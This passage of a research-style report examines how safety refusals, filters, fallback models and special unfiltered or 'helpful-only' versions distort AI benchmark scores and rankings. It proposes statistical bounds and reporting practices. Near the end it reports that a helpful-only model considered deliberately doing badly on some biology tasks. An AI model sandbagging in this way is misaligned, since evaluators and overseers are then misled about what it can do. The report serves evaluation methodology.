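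For estimating ability, though, there is less reason to count safety refusals as wrong than skipped exam questions. Students often skip a question because they can't answer it. A provider filter that blocks a request before the model starts does so without information about whether the model would have succeeded, so this kind of refusal is closer to the first row of the table than the third. Filters that act partway through a task are harder to classify, because a difficult task may require the model to take more steps and open more files, which gives the filter more chances to stop it.

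Psychometricians haven't tested any of this on AI refusals, and a benchmark panel rarely has thousands of test-takers from which to estimate a tendency to refuse.

### Predicting the refused answers from other models

Item response theory can also estimate how a model would have done on tasks it refused. The other models' results show how difficult each task is, and the model's own answers show how able it is. In the example, each model got 48 of the same 65 tasks right, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate. The method would predict that the first model gets roughly 19 of the refused tasks right, about as many as the rival did, for a full-attempt score of about 67%.

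A common extension, the two-parameter model, adds a number for how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, compared it with simple averages in simulations where some results were missing. One simulation covered eight security products and six kinds of attack, with a third of the pairings untested. A poor product was tested only on easy attacks, and the best product mostly on hard ones. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, while the two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly. Across 150 other combinations of difficulty and missing data, the model's average correlation never fell below 0.993.

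These results are probably too optimistic for real benchmarks. Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model used to analyze it, and gave each product 500 trials against each attack it faced. Scientific benchmarks usually have one to ten attempts per task. Kang also required each item to have results from at least three systems. The simulations included no refusals, and Kang warned that data missing not at random could still bias the estimates.

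The method's main weakness when applied to safety refusals is that it assumes each model has a single ability. A model could be excellent at genomics and poor at virology, perhaps because its developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. The method would then overestimate its virology score based on its genomics answers. An evaluator could estimate a separate ability for each field, but with only ten virology answers, the virology estimate would be very uncertain.

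Task difficulty can be uncertain too. If several developers' filters block the same tasks, evaluators can estimate how hard those tasks are only from the results of models with weak safeguards. Those models may also be less capable, and a task they all fail could be easy or nearly impossible for a stronger model.

Other researchers predict missing scores without estimating difficulty directly. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each task or benchmark, and use patterns in the known scores to fill in the missing ones. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) dealt with language systems that had no score on some tasks, for example because running them cost too much. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores on individual prompts, using older models that have already answered many of them.

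In the largest recent test on whole benchmarks, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model captured most of the differences between models, and their method, BenchPress, uses this to predict the missing scores. When they hid known scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the actual score. The predictions also kept 92.1% of pairwise rankings in the right order, allowing for a margin of five points.

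BenchPress could, in principle, predict a blocked biology score from a model's results in mathematics and coding. But its accuracy was measured on published scores, which are more often those of popular models on popular benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that this uneven coverage violates an assumption behind the standard theory. Scores missing because of a filter may be even less typical, and the study didn't test those. Some public biology scores may also count refusals as zero, in which case the method would learn to predict the filter's effect along with the model's ability.

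A typical error of 4.6 points is also larger than the three-point gap between the reweighted score and the prediction in the example. Such predictions could help an evaluator decide whether to run a refused benchmark another way, but they seem too rough to rank models with close scores.

### Carrying the limits into a ranking

A ranking normally needs one score per model, but an evaluator can also rank models using limits on their scores, placing one model above another only when the evidence rules out any other order. Manski's method also gives limits for the difference between two averages. The smallest possible difference is the first model's lowest possible score minus the second's highest, and the largest is the first's highest minus the second's lowest.

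In the example, the first model could be between 19 points behind the rival (48 − 67) and 16 points ahead (83 − 67), so the two can't be ranked. The first model would certainly beat a rival that scored below 48% and lose to one that scored above 83%.

If both models refuse tasks, the range of possible differences between their scores is as wide as their two score ranges combined. For two models that each refuse 35% of tasks, it spans 70 percentage points, even if they refuse the same tasks. An evaluator could narrow this range by assuming that the models would do equally well on tasks they both refuse, which might be reasonable for two versions of one model behind the same filter.

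The table adds two more models to the example. Model C refuses 10 tasks and gets 62 of the other 90 right. Model D answers all 100 and gets 55 right.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 48% | 83% | 1 to 4 |
| Rival | 67% | 67% | 1 to 3 |
| Model C | 62% | 72% | 1 to 3 |
| Model D | 55% | 55% | 3 or 4 |

A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose lowest possible score is above its highest. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of models whose highest possible score is above its lowest. Any of the first three models could be the best. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general rule for choosing between treatments with uncertain effects, which is that a treatment could be the best if its highest possible effect is at least as large as the lowest possible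 effect of every other treatment.

Without the first model, the rival and model C would share ranks 1 and 2, and model D would be third. The first model's refusals make every model's rank less certain, although the other three models' scores haven't changed. A leaderboard would be more transparent if it printed each model's range of possible ranks instead of a single order that depends on an unstated rule for refusals.

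Win rates can also be bounded, and the bounds show a problem with counting refusals as losses. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and a tie counts as half a win. The first model's win rate against the rival on the 65 shared tasks is then exactly 50%. On the 35 refused tasks, the rival got 19 right and 16 wrong. If the first model had failed them all, it would have lost 19 and tied 16. If it had got them all right, it would have tied 19 and won 16. Its win rate over all 100 tasks must therefore be between 40.5% and 58%. Counting the refusals as losses gives 32.5%, which is lower than if the model had answered every refused task wrongly.

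Counting each refusal as a loss gives a win rate of 32.5%, which is below the lowest the model could have had by attempting every task. This can happen with win rates because the rule gives the rival a win even on tasks the rival got wrong. Accuracy scores that start at zero don't have this problem, because a refusal counted as a failure scores the same as the worst possible attempt.

### Resampling by task family

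The limits account for the refused tasks but not for the choice of tasks. A different set of 100 would have given different results. This uncertainty is usually estimated with the bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculates the scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the scores vary.

Drawing tasks individually assumes that they are independent, which is wrong when they come in families that share a prompt or a dataset, as Huang and colleagues' tasks do. The program should therefore draw whole families, each with every model's answers and refusals. If the benchmark has a fixed number of tasks in each field, the program should draw families separately within each field.

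For each draw, the program calculates each model's lowest and highest scores. A cautious 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest scores to the 97.5th percentile of the highest scores. To rank one model above another, the evaluator can require the first model's lowest score to exceed the second's highest score in at least 97.5% of the draws.

If all 100 tasks in the example were independent, the interval for the first model would widen from 48–83% to about 38–90%. If the tasks instead formed 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a family, the variance would triple. The interval would then be roughly 31–96%, so wide that the benchmark would provide very little information about the model's full-attempt score.

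Reweighting can also fail when families are resampled. If the first model's ten virology-adjacent answers came from two of eight families, about one draw in ten would include neither family. The reweighted score can't be calculated for those draws, and leaving them out would make the estimate look more reliable than it is. The limits can still be calculated for those draws.

The effect of resampling by family depends on the benchmark. Kashif and colleagues kept all the responses to each prompt together in 10,000 draws. Bellibatlu and colleagues first resampled single items, then repeated the analysis with groups of items from the same source, such as the 50 topics behind their 250 relevance questions. Grouping widened no interval by more than 0.002. This result comes from a corrected version of the check, since the original program identified groups from the items' names and treated two of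 the four tasks as ungrouped. The effect will probably be larger on a benchmark where a filter blocks whole families.

Claims about a whole panel of judges need a similar adjustment for models from the same developer. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from only eight developers, and models from one developer often share training methods and filters. Adjusting for this made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Rewording seemed to have a meaningful effect on all four tasks before the adjustment, but afterward the evidence was strong enough for only two.

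## Getting the refused tasks answered another way

Statistical methods can only estimate how a model would have done on the tasks it refused. Sometimes an evaluator can get those tasks answered with the developer's permission. A second model can answer the blocked requests, an approved account can run the same model with lighter safeguards, or the developer can supply a special test version. Each option tests a different system, so the scores aren't interchangeable.

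### Handing blocked tasks to a second model

Anthropic's apps send Claude Fable 5's blocked requests to an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. If the user turns this off, a blocked message pauses the conversation instead, according to Anthropic's support pages. In the API, the fallback is optional and only a filter block triggers it, according to UK AISI's documentation for its Inspect evaluation software, so refusals that the model writes itself stay in the results. Inspect's fallback setting also works only on Anthropic's own service. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the setting, so the same test can produce a score that combines two models' answers on one service and leave blocked questions unanswered on another.

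Artificial Analysis includes fallback answers in its scores. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it ran Fable 5 at maximum effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) used what it calls Anthropic's "default" fallback, which sends blocked requests to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The label now appears in page titles such as *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, where "Max" is the effort setting. The score of 65 on that page is therefore for a combination of models, although a chart may name only Fable 5.2.

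Artificial Analysis found fallbacks in about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, and reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. We can't conclude from these figures that fallbacks became half as common, because the first counts tasks and the second counts tokens, and a short answer to an exam question uses far fewer tokens than a long agent task.

### When a fallback helps or hurts the score

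Suppose the first model hands over a share r of the tasks and averages A on the rest. If the handed-over tasks end up with an average of F, the combined score is:

(1 − r)A + rF

If the first model refuses a share r of the tasks, and the fallback averages F on them where the first model would have averaged B, the combined score equals the first model's full-attempt score plus r(F − B). The combined score is therefore too high as a measure of the first model if the fallback does better on those tasks than the first model would have, and too low if it does worse.

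For example, suppose a model passes 30% of tasks to a fallback model, averages 80 on the tasks it keeps, and would have averaged 70 on the rest. Its full-attempt score is 77. If the fallback model averages 60 on the tasks it receives, the combined score is 74, and if it averages 80, the combined score is 80. If every task triggers the fallback, the score measures only the fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows this for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, where the fallback rate was 100%.

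A developer's fallback model is usually weaker than its newest model, so combined scores will tend to be too low. But once Opus 5 became Fable 5's fallback, the combined score could be too high on some benchmarks. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 on its general index, and Opus 5 also seems to have done better on most of the DISCERN tasks that Fable 5 answered.

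The formula also helps compare the combined system with the fallback model alone. If the fallback model does equally well on the handed-over tasks in both cases, the whole difference in score comes from the tasks the first model answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% in Artificial Analysis' June test, just over 7 points ahead of its fallback, Opus 4.8, and handed over 9% of the questions. Its lead on the questions it answered was therefore about 7.7 points (7 divided by 0.91). If it had answered every question and kept the same lead on the other 9%, its overall score would have been only about 0.7 points higher.

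### What two published scores reveal

Vals AI publishes enough detail to separate the fallback models' contribution from the main model's. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated some scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The difference between the two scores shows how many assisted tasks passed. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

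| Benchmark | Assisted tasks | Combined score | Assisted tasks counted as failures | Pass rate without fallback | Pass rate with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 16.4% |

Terminal-Bench tests models on coding tasks in a command line. The SRE in SRE Bench stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed (16%), so the combined score of 22.9% describes neither group well.

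The low pass rate on assisted tasks could mean that the blocked tasks are harder, the fallback models are weaker, or the handover itself hurts performance. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations. If it also did badly on the same 195 tasks, the tasks would probably be hard. If it did much better from a fresh start, the handover would be the likely cause.

The second model can take over a task after a fair amount of work has been done. When a filter stopped Fable 5.1 during analysis in LatchBio's tests, the median run had already produced about 1,900 output tokens and executed four commands. F may therefore differ from what the second model would score by itself.

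The second model can also account for much of a headline result. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), against 55.56% without it, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

### Combined scores change over time

Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam in June and 55.5% in its September announcement. The increase could come from the looser filters that Anthropic introduced in August, a stronger fallback model or a change in how Artificial Analysis runs the test, and the scores alone don't show which.

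Over the same period, Fable 5's score on Artificial Analysis's general index fell from 64.9 to 62. Anthropic's changes to the safeguards may not explain the drop, because Artificial Analysis had also changed some of the benchmarks, including moving to a second version of its test of professional work tasks. Before attributing a change in score to a filter, an evaluator should rerun the same tasks with the same settings and check whether the number of fallbacks also changed.

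### Fable and Mythos

The most direct way to find out what a filter hides is to run the same model without it. Anthropic can do this because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied both, uses Mythos 5 results to show the model's underlying ability and Fable 5 results to show what the public gets. Its main table of results includes both for some benchmarks and only one for others:

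| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 59.0 | Not given | 49.8 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard tasks (biology) | 46.1 | Not given | 40 |

In the first two rows, where the filters rarely act, the two versions score almost the same, as expected if they are the same model.

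On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished them. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. If the two did equally well on the other attempts, Fable 5 with its fallback would have scored about 18 points lower on the refused ones (3.7 divided by 0.209). Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points overall.

The gap may have arisen because the filters mostly blocked tasks on which the newer model had its biggest advantage, or because Opus 4.8 did worse when it took over partway through. Chance could also explain much of it. Each model made 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks, and with that many attempts luck alone could produce a difference of roughly four points.

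Filters can block many questions without changing the combined score much. On GPQA Diamond, Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, less than a point above the 93.18% that Vals AI recorded for Fable 5 with its fallback, Opus 4.8, which seems to be almost as good at those questions.

Comparing scores from different testing organisations can be misleading. Mythos 5 scored 59% on Humanity's Last Exam in Anthropic's test, and Fable 5 scored 53% in Artificial Analysis' test. Most of that six-point gap probably comes from differences in how the two organisations ran the exam rather than from the filters, because Opus 4.8 also scored about four points lower in Artificial Analysis' test than in Anthropic's.

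Anthropic's published life-science scores for this generation are all for Mythos 5. They include 90.1% on organic chemistry and 66.7% on finding errors in laboratory protocols. A biologist who bought access to Fable 5 at launch would usually have received answers to such questions from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic scored at 86.2% and 59.6% on the same tests.

### Verified access

Researchers outside Anthropic can't normally repeat these comparisons because Mythos 5 is available only to approved users. An evaluation that gives only the name "Mythos 5" also leaves unclear which filters were active, because Anthropic's launch announcement used that name for both the version for cybersecurity partners and a planned version for biologists. Elsewhere, the announcement called the biologists' version Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

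Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. Running a benchmark through an account in the program tests the same model that refused, so the result can be closer to the full-attempt score than the result from a fallback.

The programme's looser safeguards may still block some tasks, so evaluators should report coverage for verified accounts too. Anthropic planned to keep the cybersecurity filter active for its first group of biologists, and a biology task that requires an agent to write code and inspect files might trigger it. A verified run with 95% coverage would still leave a five-point range of possible results on a scale from 0 to 100, but this is far narrower than for most public runs of Fable 5.

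Running the whole benchmark through both accounts is better than using the verified account only for the refused tasks, because the evaluator can then compare the accounts' scores on the tasks that both answer. If those scores are nearly equal, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the accounts differ only in their filters. If they aren't, something else may have changed, such as the model version or the instructions the service adds.

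The verified results on the other tasks directly measure B. Comparing B with the score on the tasks that both accounts answered shows whether the refused tasks were harder for that model. Huang and colleagues could test this only with other models' scores.

A score from a verified account shows what approved scientists can get from the model, but most readers can't reproduce it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises this objection to any test run without the classifiers, because the public can't use that version. The objection is right if the score is meant to help the public choose a product. It is weaker if the question is what the model can do, or if the reader is a laboratory that qualifies for the programme.

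### Test versions supplied by developers

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators special versions of a model before its release. SecureBio received several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It reported its first findings to OpenAI on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes these as variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. One of the tests was a deliberately hazardous benchmark about the screening of DNA orders, which a publicly available model should refuse. The refusal rates were very different:

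| Variant | OpenAI's biology filters | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | 100% |
| First version with filters off | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with filters off | Off | 100% |
| "Railfree" version | Off | 0% |

With the production safeguards on, the filters blocked every request, so SecureBio couldn't see whether the model itself would have refused. With the filters off, the first version almost never refused. This was surprising because earlier OpenAI test versions, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark even without filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version.

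Some of the first version's replies were also hard to classify. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence in a request with a harmless one and then continued. That is neither an open refusal nor an answer to the original task, so the 2.1% doesn't mean that the model did what it was asked in every other case.

SecureBio also tested knowledge of biology with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. The first version with filters off scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. All four variants on SecureBio's chart scored between about 59% and 62%, which suggests that the safeguards had little effect on the quality of the answers that came through. But SecureBio leaves refused responses out of these scores, so they don't show how much help a member of the public would get.

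### Why removing the filter may not be enough

A model can still refuse tasks after a filter is turned off, because it also learned to refuse in training. OpenAI lists these learned refusals as a separate layer of its cybersecurity safeguards.

SecureBio encountered this in an earlier assessment too. OpenAI disabled its biology filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but the model still refused the highest-level planning steps in ABLE, a protein-design benchmark. It had the best results of any model on the steps it attempted, but this answered-only result has the usual problems, even though the evaluators had special access.

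Learned refusals can also vary between users. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's training lets the company make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as high risk. A similar setting might explain why two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model refused 2.1% and 100% of the same requests, though OpenAI may have changed the model in some other way.

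To measure a model's ability on tasks it has learned to refuse, evaluators need a version with no filters and no learned refusals, which SecureBio calls "railfree" (also known as "helpful-only"). On the hazardous DNA-screening benchmark, the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Scoring the public versions' refusals as zero would have made both models appear to have no ability.

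### Why a helpful-only version may have different abilities

A helpful-only version differs from the public model in its training as well as its filters. Training a version without learned refusals may also change how it reasons, follows instructions or uses tools, which could make it better or worse at science.

The two versions may also come from different stages of training. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected that version to have broadly similar abilities to the final model in risky areas, but didn't compare the two directly. That expectation is reasonable for a broad judgement about risk, but a difference too small to affect that judgement could easily reverse the order of two models on a leaderboard.

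Training may not remove every refusal. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of its model still considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, though it judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Deliberately poor work is a worse problem for an evaluator than an open refusal, because the low score looks like inability.

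An evaluator can check for these differences by giving both versions ordinary tasks that neither refuses. If their scores match, the helpful-only version is a more credible substitute on the tasks the public version refuses. The check isn't conclusive, because the two versions could be equally good at cell biology and still differ in the areas that safety training targets.

### Evaluators don't all get the same access

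SecureBio had versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without filters, but most evaluators can use only the public service. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before release, but with its filters and fallback in place. Some organisations couldn't use even the public version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its questions are private and Anthropic requires customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

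Unequal access to unfiltered models can bias a comparison. Suppose one developer gives an evaluator a version without filters and a second developer offers only its public service. The first model answers all 100 tasks and scores 70%. The second refuses 50 tasks and scores 75% on the rest. The second model looks better, but if it had attempted all 100 tasks, its score could have been anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. If the evaluator instead counts refusals as zero, the second model scores 37.5%, and its developer's decision not to provide special access looks like a lack of scientific ability in the model.

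Developers also choose who gets access to which versions, and for how long. SecureBio, for example, had GPT-5.5 without biology filters only from 2 to 9 April 2026. Outsiders usually can't rerun such tests, and the version tested may differ from the one later released, as happened when OpenAI replaced the first unfiltered version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Disclosure helps with some of this. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to stating which configurations it could use for each evaluation and to saying publicly if its access was inadequate. It also refuses funding that depends on the results. Other evaluators could adopt the same rules, and leaderboards could show the access type beside each score. When access differs between models, the fairest ranking uses the public version of each and reports results from special versions separately.

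### Why rewording a task changes the test

If an evaluator without special access rewords a refused task until the model answers it, the model will have answered a different task. For instance, a model can use a protein's name to identify the relevant published research. Replacing the name with a general description could make the task harder by removing that information, or easier by removing a detail the model would have had to handle correctly.

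Rewording only the tasks that one model refused gives that model a different test from its rivals. If an evaluator has a legitimate reason to revise a prompt, such as an ambiguous instruction, every model should attempt the new version. The evaluator can then measure how much the change affected difficulty by comparing the scores of models that answered both versions. If those models average 60% on the original wording and 72% on the new one, the new wording is easier, so a model's answer to it can't simply replace its refusal of the original.

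A larger change can make the benchmark measure something else. An agent that refuses a task may still judge whether someone should accept it, as in the second version of BioSecBench-Refusal, but that judgement contains no analysis to grade, so it can't be used to measure how well the agent would have done the science.
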